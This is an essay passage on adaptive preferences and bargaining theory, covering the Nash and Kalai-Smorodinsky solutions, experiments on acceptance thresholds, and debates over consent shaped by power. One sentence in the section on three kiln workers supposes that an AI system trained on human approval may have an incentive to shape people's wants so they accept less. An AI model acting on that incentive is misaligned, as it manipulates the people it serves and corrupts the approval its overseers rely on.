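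Nash then sets out conditions that a solution should meet. The parties should not settle on one deal if another would be better for both. If their situations are exactly alike, they should gain equally. If they would choose a certain deal from a wide range, they should still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable. And since the units of utility are arbitrary, changing them should not change the deal. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains in utility over the disagreement point.

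It isn't obvious why anyone would bargain by multiplying, but Sen points out that a procedure Frederik Zeuthen described in 1930 leads to the same result. The parties move from one proposed deal to another whenever one side would gain a larger percentage of its utility than the other would lose, and they stop when no such move remains. Someone who loses only a small percentage of her utility when she gives up a unit will therefore keep giving up units.

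Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition about unavailable deals with the requirement, roughly, that a person should not lose when the range of possible deals improves in her favour. This leads to a different rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept.

### Dividing 100 units

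Suppose a strong party and a weak party can share 100 rupees if they agree on a division, and both get nothing if they don't. The strong party values *x* rupees at *x*. The weak party values *y* rupees at *y* to the power *a*, where *a* is at most 1. If *a* is 1, every rupee matters equally to her. If *a* is 0.5, she needs four rupees to be twice as well off as with one, and if *a* is 0.25, she needs sixteen. She always prefers more to less, but the lower *a* is, the less the later rupees matter to her.

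Nash's solution maximises (100 − *y*) × *y*^*a*, which gives the weak party 100*a*/(1 + *a*) units. She gets 50 if *a* is 1, 33.3 if it is 0.5 and 20 if it is 0.25. Zeuthen's procedure shows why she gets only 20 when *a* is 0.25. Starting from an equal split, moving one unit from her to him raises his utility by 2% and lowers hers by only about 0.5%, so the unit moves. They stop when he has 80 and she has 20, because moving one more unit would raise his utility by 1.25% and lower hers by about the same percentage.

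The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets (100 − *y*)/100 equal to (*y*/100)^*a*, so that each party gets the same fraction of the utility they would get from having all 100 units. The weak party gets 50, 38.2 and 27.6 units for the same three values of *a*. She loses less than under Nash's solution, but still gets little more than a quarter of the units in the last case.

She might also want little because she values every unit equally up to some limit and doesn't value units beyond it. The table shows her share for both kinds of want, along with some cases in which she would still have something if no deal were reached.

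| How she values units | Worth of her disagreement point, in units | Her share under Nash | Her share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equally (*a* = 1) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 0 | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| *a* = 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 27.6 |
| Equally up to 60, nothing beyond | 0 | 50 | 37.5 |
| Equally up to 20, nothing beyond | 0 | 20 | 16.7 |
| All equally (*a* = 1) | 40 | 70 | 70 |
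| All equally (*a* = 1) | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| *a* = 0.25 | 40 | 67.2 | 67.5 |

A woman who wants only 20 units gets all 20 under Nash's solution, so by her own standards she could not have done better. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution she gets 16.7, five sixths of what she wants, while the man she is bargaining with gets five sixths of the total.

The two solutions differ more when her limit is 60. Under Nash's solution, she gets 50 units whether or not she wants units 61 to 100. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, losing interest in those units leaves her with 12.5 fewer, because it lowers the maximum against which the rule measures her gain. If real bargains work more like Kalai-Smorodinsky, people can end up with less by giving up hopes they had no prospect of fulfilling. For example, a worker who stops imagining that she could ever run the kiln might get a lower wage as a carrier.

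The woman in Sen's account, who thinks of her family's welfare when asked about her own, doesn't exactly fit either of these patterns. To represent her, suppose she values all her own units equally and each of her husband's units a quarter as much, while he values only his own. Nash's solution then gives her 33.3. If she values his units half as much as hers, it gives her nothing, since a deal in which he takes everything already seems to her far better than no deal. If he cared about her units to the same degree, they would be back to 50 each, so she gets less because the concern runs in only one direction. It doesn't follow that she has made a mistake, and Sen himself distinguishes a person's well-being from the other goals she may have. But the bargain gives her husband more because she cares about him, whether or not she would have chosen that on reflection.

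### Disagreement points and final offers

In this example, the weak party again values every unit equally, but she could get something worth 40 units elsewhere. The strong party still gets nothing without a deal. Nash's solution now gives her 70, which is the 40 she could have had anyway plus half of the remaining 60. If someone persuades her that her alternative is worth only 10, and the strong party knows that she believes it, she gets 55.

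Neither her real alternative nor her wants have changed. She still gains from the deal, but only 15 units instead of 30. The strong party's share has risen from 30 to 45 because she has a false belief about something outside the bargain. A husband who tells his wife that she could never manage alone may be gaining in this way, and so may an employer who says that nobody else is hiring. The arithmetic is the same if her alternative loses its worth because she has stopped wanting it, for example if she comes to think of life outside the marriage as shameful.

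Nash assumed that the parties were equally skilled. In many bargains between a strong party and a weak one, the strong party names a figure and the weak party can only accept or refuse it. If the strong party knows the least she would accept, he will offer that, or a fraction more to make sure she accepts. If her threshold is 40, she gets about 40, and if it falls to 10, she gets about 10. She loses a whole unit for each unit her threshold falls, whereas under Nash's solution she loses only half a unit for each unit her disagreement point falls.

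A strong party who deals with many people usually can't see each person's threshold and has to make everyone the same offer. Suppose their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 60, and his best offer is 50. About a sixth of the people turn it down, but if he raised it, he would lose more on everybody else than he would gain from the extra acceptances. Now suppose the whole group has come to expect less, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20. His best offer falls to 20, and everybody accepts it. A woman who would have settled for 5 units gets 50 in the first group, because he can't tell her apart from the others, but only 20 in the second. Much of the loss from one person's low expectations therefore falls on other people, and a person who expects little is fairly safe as long as her neighbours expect more.

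### Being easily pleased

A bargainer doesn't do worse just because small things make her happy. Suppose a weak party gets four times as much satisfaction as the strong party from every unit. Under Nash's solution she still gets 50, because multiplying all her utilities by four multiplies every possible product of the two parties' gains by four, so the same split still gives the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't change either, because it uses each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could gain. In both theories a cheerful person and a gloomy one get the same share if they would make the same choices, including choices among gambles. Being easily pleased hurts her only if it makes later units matter less to her compared with earlier ones, or if it changes what her disagreement point is worth to her.

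Wanting less may even help a bargainer. Someone who has learned to live contentedly on very little might not mind much if the deal falls through. In that case her acceptance threshold is high, and she is probably quite hard to exploit. Similarly, Matthew the trumpeter had an advantage over Luke because he minded the noise less. "Wanting less" can mean wanting less from the deal, which lowers a bargainer's share, or minding less about having no deal, which raises it.

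Other rules do respond to how pleased people are, such as a rule that gives both sides equal satisfaction. Under that rule, the woman who is four times as easily pleased would get 20 units and the strong party 80, since 20 units please her as much as 80 please him. If she were four times as hard to please, she would get the 80. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied rules of this general kind, which require comparing one person's utility with another's. Nash's utilities can't be compared this way because each person's scale is arbitrary. An equal-satisfaction rule gives the least to people who are satisfied with little, the people Sen was worried about, even though it sounds kinder than Nash's.

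### Caution and desperation

Because Nash derives utility from choices among gambles, the number *a* in the example describes her attitude to risk. If *a* is 1, she values a coin toss between all 100 units and none as much as 50 units for certain. If *a* is 0.5, she values it as much as a certain 25, and if *a* is 0.25, as much as just over 6. In this theory, her apparent declining interest in later units is a strong dislike of ending up with nothing.

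Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that this result is more fragile than most economists think. It holds if one bargainer is more cautious than another about every gamble. But a bargainer who is more cautious about nearly all gambles can still be the tougher opponent, as long as the exceptions are gambles that risk a breakdown of the talks or something about as bad. In Nash's theory, attitudes to gambles among good outcomes do not affect toughness.

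The result can also fail when the deal itself is a gamble that might leave a bargainer worse off than no deal, because a cautious person needs better terms before she will sign. Osborne modelled bargaining as a contest of holding out, in which neither side knows everything about the other, and found that greater caution on one side could leave the opponent worse off.

Rausser and Simon's point about bad outcomes makes it harder to read a low *a* as contentment. If the first few units decide whether a woman eats, she too will value those units enormously and the later ones much less. She may want a great deal more than she has but be unable to risk losing what is on offer. Nash's formula gives 20 units each to the contented woman and the desperate one, and an observer who saw only their choices could not tell them apart. The formula therefore shows how much smaller her share would be if she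 valued later units less, but a low share is not evidence that she has adapted.

It also suggests that a secure alternative would help both women. If the weak party's *a* is 0.25 but she has 40 units to fall back on, Nash's solution gives her 67.2, compared with 70 if *a* were 1. The same difference in *a* lowered her share by 30 units when she had nothing to fall back on, but here it lowers it by less than 3. The value she places on her share rises steeply near zero and fairly slowly above 40, and once she is sure of 40, only the part above 40 matters. A secure alternative therefore raises her share directly and also protects her from most of the effect of wanting less.

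The alternative must be secure, though. Suppose that without the deal she would have an even chance of 80 units or nothing. If *a* is 1, that chance is as good to her as 40 for certain, and she will refuse a final offer below 40. If *a* is 0.25, she will accept anything above 5. Jayamma's alternative was irregular too, so we can explain why she took a low but steady wage without supposing that she wanted little.

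### Changing her values before the bargain

Bargaining theory normally takes both parties' values as fixed. But if the division depends on the weaker party's values, the stronger party has a reason to change them before they bargain. The bargain then has two stages. In the first he can use resources to shape her preferences, and in the second they bargain as before.

In the 100-unit example with nothing to fall back on, lowering her *a* from 1 to 0.25 raises his share under Nash's solution from 50 to 80, so he should be willing to spend up to 30 units to bring this about. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the same change gains him 22.4 units. If he spends 10 units on it under Nash's solution, he ends up with 70 and she ends up with 20. Together they have 10 units less than when they started, because his spending added nothing to the total.

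How bad this looks depends on which preferences we use to judge it. Getting 20 units is 40% as good as getting 50 by her baseline preferences, the ones she had before he started, but about 80% as good by her new ones. If he surveyed her afterwards, she could truthfully say she didn't mind very much, and the survey would record a fairly small loss.

How the parties bargain determines which change to her wants or beliefs benefits the stronger party most. If they negotiate on equal terms and she has no alternative, he gains by reducing her interest in the later units. If she has a secure alternative worth 40, reducing that interest gains him less than 3 units, while persuading her that the alternative is worth only 10 gains him 15. If he makes a final offer, the same persuasion gains him 30, and reducing her interest in later units gains him nothing as long as what she would have without the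 deal is certain. Under a rule of equal satisfaction, he would do best to make her happier with every unit she gets. A strong party who understood this would work on whichever want or belief gained him most under the method of bargaining in use, rather than try to lower her expectations across the board.

He may also get the benefit without trying. Sen describes feedback transmission, in which the winner of one round gets better education or work, and so a stronger position in the next, whether or not anybody planned it. The same could happen with wants. If she learns from years of getting 20 units to care little about the rest, her values shift in his favour, and her daughters may start with those values. The two-stage model also covers this case, with the price of the first stage set at zero.

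She might protect herself by misrepresenting her preferences. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analysed bargaining as a game in which each side first chooses which utility function to present. In the 100-unit example, her share under Nash's solution rises with *a*, so if she can claim any value up to 1, she should claim 1. He should do the same, and they split the units equally whatever they really want. She could get the same result by sending a representative who cares about every unit equally, which may be part of what a good union negotiator does. But these defences work only if the strong party can't see through the claim, and Nash assumed that each side knows the other's tastes. And if she doesn't much care about the later units, she has little motive to pretend that she does.

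In Sobel's game, each person chooses only the utilities they report. Preference shaping lets one side affect the other side's actual utilities, and the weak party usually cannot do anything comparable in return.

### Dividing the units themselves

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to use a rule that doesn't depend on her values. If the parties must split the 100 units equally, she gets 50 whether *a* is 1 or 0.25, and whatever she thinks of her alternative. The strong party then can't get a larger share by changing her values or her view of the alternative.

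Bargaining theorists have mostly not taken this route. De Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, notes that most of economics describes a bargain in terms of goods, while bargaining theorists usually describe it in terms of the utilities it could produce, so two bargains over quite different things count as the same problem if they offer the same possible utilities. Describing a bargain in goods does not by itself make the division independent of wants. De Clippel shows that one can restate Nash's theory in terms of goods and recover his solution by adding the condition that preferences about infeasible deals make no difference. Preferences about feasible deals still affect the division in that solution.

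There is a good reason to let people's preferences count: when goods differ, we need preferences to decide who gets which things. In an example from Nash's paper, Bill and Jack own various small objects and have no money. Jack has a pen that is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to himself. Under Nash's solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, a toy and a knife, and each of them gains on his own scale. A rule that dealt out objects without regard to preferences could easily leave the pen with Jack. It is less clear that we need preferences to decide how much each person gets in total. Bill and Jack could instead start with equal amounts of money and buy what they like. Someone who liked cheap things would then have money left over rather than a smaller share.

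Ignoring her wants may also seem wasteful. In the 100-unit example, if she has no use for more than 20 units, an equal split gives her 30 that she doesn't want, which would be a serious objection if her wants were permanent. But if she lost interest in them because she had never had them, she might find a use for them within a week. If not, she can save them or give them away.

That last possibility limits how much the rule protects her. An equal split gives her 50, but if the strong party has persuaded her that she needs only 20, he can ask for the other 30 back the next day. Gauthier's proviso left the slaves' grandchildren with the same gap in protection. To close it, the rule would have to stop her from agreeing to less. Minimum wage laws generally do this, since a worker cannot waive the minimum even if she would be content with less.

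## Do people come to want less, or only settle for less?

A contented woman and a desperate one can accept the same deal and get the same share, as they did under Nash's solution. So we can't tell from the deal alone whether someone has stopped wanting more or only stopped asking for it.

### Five reasons for a quiet yes

Suppose a woman carries bricks for four rupees a day and never complains. Her desires may have changed, so that a fifth rupee would mean little to her. She may want the fifth rupee as much as ever but have come to regard four as ordinary pay, and so not resent it. She may not know that a kiln across the river pays six. She may be afraid of what the owner, or her husband, would do if she asked for more. Or she may know her options, have concluded that nobody will pay her more than four, and see no point in complaining.

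Only a change in her desires is clearly an adaptive preference. Getting used to low pay comes close, because it changes how she feels about an offer, though not what she would like to have. What would lead her to ask for more also depends on which explanation is right.

| Why she says yes | What would change her answer | Would she take a better job if she trusted the offer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She no longer wants much more | Living in better conditions for a while, if anything | Only if taking it cost her little |
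| She has got used to low pay | Seeing people like her earn more | Yes |
| She does not know of better terms | Hearing about them | Yes |
| She is afraid to ask | Secrecy or protection | Yes, if it was safe |
| Nothing better is available | A better alternative | Yes, at once |

Researchers can rarely run these tests cleanly outside a laboratory. A frightened woman may not believe that her answer will stay secret. Telling a woman that other kilns pay six rupees informs her about her options, but it may also change her idea of normal pay.

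### Getting used to low offers

The ultimatum game rules out several of these explanations. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder, who accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. Responders refuse offers of 20% about half the time, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. All responders know the sum and have the same alternative, and if they meet a new partner every round, they have little to fear from refusing. So if two groups with different histories treat the same offer differently, the reason is presumably something they carried over from earlier rounds.

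In *Computational Substrates of Norms and Their Violations during Social Exchange* (Xiang, Lohrenz and Montague, 2013), 127 adults played the responder for 60 rounds, accepting or refusing a share of $20 in each. They believed they faced a new partner every round, but the experimenters had generated the offers. One group first received 30 offers averaging $4, while another received 30 averaging $12. Both groups then received 30 offers averaging $8. In this second half, players used to low offers refused offers of $6 to $8 less often than players used to high ones. They also rated themselves happier with offers of $6 to $9, on a nine-point scale from a sad face to a happy one.

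The researchers explain the difference by a running expectation. In their model, a responder starts by expecting an even split, or $10, and gives that expectation as much weight as four actual offers. Each new offer moves the expectation towards it. After 30 offers of $4, he expects about $4.70, and after 30 offers of $12, he expects about $11.80. An offer is worth its value in dollars, less a penalty for each dollar by which it falls short of what he expected. At the median penalty of 1.75, an offer of $6 is worth 6 to a responder who expects $4.70 and about −4 to one who expects $11.80, who will probably refuse it. The players' ratings of their feelings rose by about 0.6 of a point for each dollar by which an offer exceeded their expectations.

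Nothing here suggests that the players had come to want money less. In the model, a dollar always has the same value, and only the point of comparison moves. The main result also compares people used to poor offers with people used to generous ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the first group expecting less and how much from the second expecting more.

Morasse, Beauchamp and colleagues (2022), in *How do children adapt their fairness norm?*, tested whether children accept less after a run of low offers. They gave thirty children aged 7 to 11 three blocks of 20 offers, each a share of 20 tokens that they could exchange for a small gift. The offers averaged 8 tokens in the first block, 4 in the second and 8 again in the third. The children refused about one and a half fewer offers in the last block than in the first, a fall of 7.75 percentage points. Their reported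 happiness did not rise, averaging 7.30 out of 9 in the first block and 7.12 in the last, a difference well within chance. If these results are taken at face value, the children had begun to settle for less without liking it any better. The researchers warn that children's ratings of their own feelings are imprecise. The study also had no comparison group whose offers averaged 8 tokens throughout, so some of the fall in refusals may have come from practice or boredom.

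### What people count as fair

Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues suggested in 1986 that terms people at first see as unfair may in time become the standard by which they judge later ones. Herz and Taubinsky's *What Makes a Price Fair?* (2018) tested the idea in three experiments with 444 people, using competition to produce good and bad offers. In one market, two proposers competed for a single responder and offered an average of 78 chips out of 100. In the other, two responders competed for one proposer, who offered an average of only 31. After fifteen rounds, everyone moved to an ordinary ultimatum game with one proposer and one responder. Before seeing each offer, responders had to state the smallest number of chips they would accept.

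In the first round of the new game, responders used to good offers demanded 49 chips on average and those used to bad offers demanded 36. The gap narrowed with time but averaged about 10 chips over fifteen rounds. Both groups were settling for a smaller share of the money than of the chips, because each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. A responder who accepted 49 chips got about 24% of the money, and one who accepted 36 got about 16%. First demands also varied a great deal for other reasons, since the market responders came from accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

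The experiment comes close to measuring an acceptance threshold, but it doesn't show why the threshold moved. If a responder gets *x* chips, the two players have 300 − 2*x* units of money between them, counting his chips as one unit each and the proposer's as three. Suppose he feels entitled to a share *r* of that money, and each unit he falls short lowers his satisfaction by *β* units. The fewest chips he will accept is then 300*βr*/(2*βr* + *β* + 1). The two averages fit if everybody minds a shortfall equally, with *β* at 0.67, but people used to bad offers feel entitled to about 40% of the money and people used to good offers to about 60%. They also fit if everybody thinks half is fair, but people used to bad offers mind a shortfall about half as much (*β* is 0.46 for them and 0.94 for people used to good offers).

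Someone used to bad offers may think that 36 chips is not so far from fair, or he may think it just as unfair as anyone else does but be less bothered. Herz and Taubinsky acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data which is true. Nussbaum's two descriptions of Jayamma, as untroubled and as resigned to a bad deal, differ in much the same way.

Two further experiments separated the effect of people's own earnings from the effect of the offers they had seen. In one, proposers from the first phase became responders in the second, so people who had done well by making low offers now had to state the lowest offer they would accept. In the other, everybody learned the average offers in both markets. Between half and three quarters of the effect came from the offers people had seen, and the rest from their own earnings. A woman might therefore come to accept low pay partly by watching what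 her neighbours accept, even before she has done the work herself.

These shifts took place within a single session, so they are a poor model of forty-five years at a kiln, and they could understate or overstate the effect. A lifetime of low offers might fix an expectation far more firmly. But the players had only pocket money at stake, and people may find it easier to revise their view of $6 out of $20 than their view of going hungry.

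### Satisfaction during years of poverty

If people generally became content with deprivation, those who became poor and stayed poor would be dissatisfied at first and then recover. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, looked for this recovery in data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction was lower when people were poor, and lower still when their poverty was more severe. It showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor. They summarize the finding as "poverty starts bad and stays bad". They also examined why people had become poor and found no cause that would explain the lack of adaptation.

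The German findings are better evidence on adaptation than the survey of widows near Calcutta, which questioned each person only once and so couldn't show whether anyone's feelings had changed. Sen worried about officials who look for hardship by asking people how satisfied they are. In Germany, such an official would have found the poor fairly easily, including those who had been poor for some time.

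But most of the people in Sen's examples have always been poor, while a German who falls into poverty has usually known something better, and that difference could matter. The German also sees better-off people around her, and if the experiments on fair offers are any guide, seeing what they get should help keep her expectations up. Jayamma had carried bricks since she was young, and the women around her did the same work for the same money. We can learn little about people who have always been poor from a study of people who become poor, and poor Germans seldom go without clean water.

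The panel evidence therefore rules out the general claim that poor people get used to being poor, but not narrower claims about people whose deprivation is lifelong and shared by everyone they know. It also gives us less reason to infer that people who accept a bargain are content with it. Many of these dissatisfied people must have gone on working for low wages and paying high rents, presumably without much complaint to the employer or the landlord.

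### Making the best of a bad deal

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that most of the people described in the literature on adaptive preferences only settle for less. The argument depends on separating preference from desire. A desire, as Baber thinks Nussbaum uses the word, is something a person feels, like a craving, and it hurts when she can't satisfy it. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given time to think and the relevant information. A dieter who no longer craves cheese, and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, still prefers cheese to tofu, because she would buy cheese if someone invented one that wasn't fattening.

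Baber applies this to Jayamma by ranking three outcomes. Jayamma would most like a better job. Her second choice is to keep her current job without feeling angry about it, and her third is to keep it and feel angry. Since no better job was available, she was wise to spare herself the anger, and her calm doesn't show that she preferred low pay. Baber calls it highly speculative for Nussbaum to claim that Jayamma had no sense of her own rights, and objects that Nussbaum had not discussed such ideas with her.

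Vasanti stayed with her violent husband because she was mistaken about her options. She preferred a home without beatings to one with them, and either to the street. She thought the street was her only alternative, because families in her community did not usually take back a daughter who had left her husband. Her family was willing to, and when she found that out, she left. On this reading, the women in Andhra Pradesh had also preferred clean water all along, and they learned from the government programme that they had some chance of getting it.

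For contrast, Baber describes the bank employees whom a robber held hostage in a Stockholm vault in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the kidnappers. She later said that people's values and morals change in some way in such a situation. The hostages weren't eager to be rescued, whereas Vasanti left once she could. Baber concludes that real changes of preference happen but are rare, among poor women as among everyone else.

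Surveys about wife-beating look like a harder case for this view. In Rwanda, 96% of women said that the practice could be justified. Baber suggests that many respondents were reporting the local rules rather than endorsing them, particularly if they knew of no others. The share of women who accepted the practice fell from 44% to 21% in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39% to 10% in Benin over a similar period. Across the countries studied, secondary schooling and household wealth were most consistently associated with rejecting it, which Baber attributes to educated women knowing how people live elsewhere. That is plausible, but a change in the women's values would produce the same figures. In many of these countries, women who worked for pay were at least as likely as other women to say that a beating could be justified, which fits poorly with Sen's suggestion that outside work makes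 women more aware of their own interests.

Baber's argument is most convincing about Vasanti, who wanted the violence to stop and left when she could. As a general account, it succeeds partly because of how it defines preference. If a preference is whatever someone would choose with full information, then a woman who takes a better job when one is offered must have preferred it all along. Elster's fox also jumps for the grapes when they come within reach. Elster would say that the fox stopped wanting them and then started again, while Baber says that he never stopped preferring them. Watching him jump won't show who is right, but asking beforehand would help. If someone had asked Jayamma whether she would like to learn moulding, Baber's account predicts that she would have said yes, while a woman in the fox's state of mind might have said that moulding was dull and she was happier carrying.

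A bargain depends on how much a person would risk for a better outcome as well as on which outcome she prefers, so adaptation can shrink her share without changing her ranking of outcomes. Baber finds it unlikely that the women in Andhra Pradesh would ever have said that they disliked clean water or enjoyed malnutrition, and that must be right. The weak party in the 100-unit example would likewise take any better offer made to her, even when *a* is 0.25. Her preferences pass Baber's test, yet she ends up with a much smaller share.

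### Compliance as a strategy

Other critics have looked at what people do while they appear to comply. Bina Agarwal's *'Bargaining' and Gender Relations* (1997) disputes Sen's suggestion that women in traditional households often fail to see their own interests. A woman who puts her family first may be looking after herself in the only way open to her. In South Asia, for example, many women give up their share of the family land to their brothers. A brother who has the land may take his sister in if her marriage fails, but probably won't if she has taken him to court. Agarwal also points to women who save money in secret or sell household goods behind their husbands' backs, which suggests that they do have a sense of their own separate interests. She thinks such women mainly lack the means to pursue those interests.

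In *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988), the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti explains how a woman could knowingly support a system that treats her badly. Under what she calls classic patriarchy, a young bride moves into her husband's family home, where she ranks below all the men and her mother-in-law. If she has sons, she will one day be the mother-in-law and have authority over their wives. If the rules change before then, she will have endured the low position without gaining the authority that was meant to follow. Kandiyoti thought this helped to explain why some women resist changes that would seem to free them, especially when nothing replaces the protection the old rules had promised. She also thought the prospect of later power encouraged women to absorb the system's values, so calculation is only part of her explanation.

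The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott collected evidence about what subordinates say when their superiors are not listening. He lived in a Malaysian rice village in the late 1970s and described in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) how poor villagers were polite to rich farmers in public but criticized them in private, pilfered from them, and worked slowly on purpose. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he called the private talk a *hidden transcript*. He found little historical support for the claim that subordinates come to believe in the arrangements that keep them down, or for the weaker claim that they come to think those arrangements inevitable. He allowed that people might come to believe in their own subordination in special circumstances, such as when they can expect to rise to the top themselves, as Kandiyoti's brides can, or when they are closely watched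 and too isolated from one another to talk privately.

Scott's evidence is a good reason to distrust workers who say they are content when the owner is present. It is less useful for finding out how much people want. The poor villagers complained largely that the rich had stopped giving the charity and work that custom required, and customary charity is quite a modest thing to demand. Someone can bitterly resent her superiors in private and still want little by the standards of people who grew up with more.

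### More than one reason at once

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. Vasanti may have both misjudged her chances of escape, as Baber says, and lacked the idea that she had a right to be free of the violence, as Nussbaum says. The misjudgement better explains why she stayed, while the missing idea may better explain why she saw her husband's behaviour as bad luck rather than something to report to the police.

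A person's reason for accepting less can also change over time. On Elster's account, she has to settle for less before she can come to want less. A woman might take a low wage at twenty because she has no better offer, keep quiet about it at thirty because she has seen people punished for complaining, and by fifty have no strong wish for anything else. Her daughters, who have watched her, may start out without that wish.

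This makes it hard to say how much of any particular agreement comes from adaptation, but we may not always need to know. Suppose the same weak party, with *a* at 0.25, could be sure of 40 units elsewhere but believes she has nothing to fall back on. Restoring her old wants would raise her share under Nash's solution from 20 units to 50, but telling her about the alternative would raise it even further, to 67.2, with her wants unchanged.

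## Does it matter who caused the acceptance?

Telling a woman about a better job can raise her pay, regardless of what made her content with less. But the cause may still affect whether her employer can rely on her agreement to the lower pay, particularly if the employer made her content with it.

### Three women at three kilns

Suppose three women carry bricks at three different kilns for four rupees a day. In each case the work is worth ten rupees to the owner, the woman has nowhere else to go, and she honestly says that four is enough.

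Leela grew up in a dry valley where nobody has ever had much. When the kiln owner arrived last year, the people there already wanted little. Meena works at a kiln whose owner has never let women learn moulding. He did this to save on training and gave no thought to what the women wanted, but after thirty years they have stopped wanting to mould. Radha's employer worked out that contented carriers are cheap, so he pays for the village school on condition that the teachers tell girls that a good woman is satisfied with what she gets, and the girls have come to believe it.

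The women's histories make no difference for several purposes. An official who took their contentment as a sign that they were doing well would, in all three cases, be making the error Sen described. Nash's solution would give each woman the same share, because it depends only on what people want, not on how they came to want it. If any of the kilns closed, a woman would lose her income.

The women's histories matter when an employer offers a woman's contentment as his defence. Leela's employer can truthfully say that he didn't cause hers, though that is a weak defence if he could pay nine rupees and still make a profit. Meena's employer caused hers by his own conduct, so Elster's argument about the fox applies to him. Radha's employer paid to bring hers about.

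If Radha's yes counts in full, other owners have a reason to copy the school, as long as the lessons cost less than they save in wages. An AI system trained on people's approval may have a similar incentive. Leela's employer cannot make the valley drier, so counting her yes gives him no reason to make anyone want less. It may, however, give him a reason not to help dig a well.

Radha's acceptance is also weaker evidence about her wage than Leela's is about hers. Leela's wants have nothing to do with this offer, so she might well refuse if the owner cut the wage to two rupees. Radha's employer can adjust the lessons to whatever he plans to pay, and the better he is at this, the less her acceptance depends on the terms.

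### Injustice as the cause

All three women sincerely want what they say they want, and there is nothing wrong with wanting little. *Consent and the formation of preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that if preferences are genuine and their content is untroubling, whatever weakens the consent must lie in how they were formed. Virginia Woolf described a woman she called the Angel in the House, who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. Pettigrew (2024) suspects, in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, that we would find the same self-denial strange but almost laudable in a man who had reached it by reflection in a fairly equal society.

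Every preference has causes, so we need to know which causes matter. David Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) accepts that adaptive preferences involve a fault of rationality but doubts that this fault matters morally or politically. For Enoch, the important question is whether they also involve a fault of autonomy. As Pettigrew explains the criterion, a preference has this fault if conditions that violated the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. A teenager who comes to prefer philosophy after discovering that she has little talent for music and a good deal for philosophy has adapted to a natural limit, whereas a woman who values going hungry so that her husband can overeat has adapted to a society that wrongs her.

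Leela resembles the teenager, and Meena the hungry woman. Radha is harder to classify. If nobody has excluded her from anything, the injustice must lie in the lessons, and we would already need to know what is wrong with them.

Pettigrew doubts that injustice always has this effect. He imagines a gay man who prides himself on solving his own problems but cannot stop street attacks and police intimidation alone. The man grudgingly joins an activist group and comes to value collective work so much that he would no longer choose to win by himself. Oppression shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices the man bases on it nonautonomous.

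Pettigrew's other objection is that the criterion may be circular. A society might offer women roles in which they care for others and men roles in which they pursue their own interests. Women would become somewhat altruistic and men somewhat self-centred, and everyone would get what they want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether people's preferences are suspect, but under Enoch's criterion, whether their preferences are suspect depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks there may then be no fact of the matter. The objection barely weakens the criticism of Meena's employer, since one can think it unjust to bar women from training however they feel about it. It is more troubling in Radha's case, because the better the lessons work, the fewer frustrated wants are left to show that anything is wrong.

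### The manufacture of consent

The American journalist Walter Lippmann, who had written propaganda leaflets for the US Army in the First World War, wrote about "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He thought psychology and mass communication had greatly improved the old art of winning support for leaders. He was less hostile to this art than later users of his phrase. He doubted that ordinary people could know enough about distant events to direct policy, and he wanted independent experts to supply the facts. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky argued that concentrated ownership, dependence on advertisers and reliance on official sources lead American journalists to select news that suits the powerful, mostly without anyone giving orders.

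In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes made the idea part of a general account of power. Robert Dahl had measured power by looking at who gets their way when people openly disagree, so he would notice the kiln owner's power if the carriers asked for five rupees and were refused. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had replied that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision, as they would if the carriers wanted five rupees but knew better than to ask. In both accounts the losers have a grievance, even if they keep it to themselves. Lukes added a third dimension, in which power shapes what people perceive and want so that no grievance arises, and it never occurs to the carriers to ask for five rupees.

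It is difficult to show that power explains why someone has no complaint. Lukes used Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago regulated air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did so only in 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power delayed the issue with little action on its part. Lukes thought it safe to assume that, other things being equal, people would rather not breathe poison, so their inaction needed explaining. Most other wants are harder to assume. Silence can also hide discontent, as it did among Scott's villagers, who criticized the rich in private. Anyone who claims that power has removed a grievance has to say what people would otherwise have wanted and how power made the difference.

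### Williams's critical theory principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state merely dominates people unless it offers them a justification of its power that they can accept. *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops* (Newey, 2019) takes from him the example of the Spartans, who simply dominated the Helots. But rulers who control what people learn could meet Williams's condition by training them to accept whatever justification the rulers offer.

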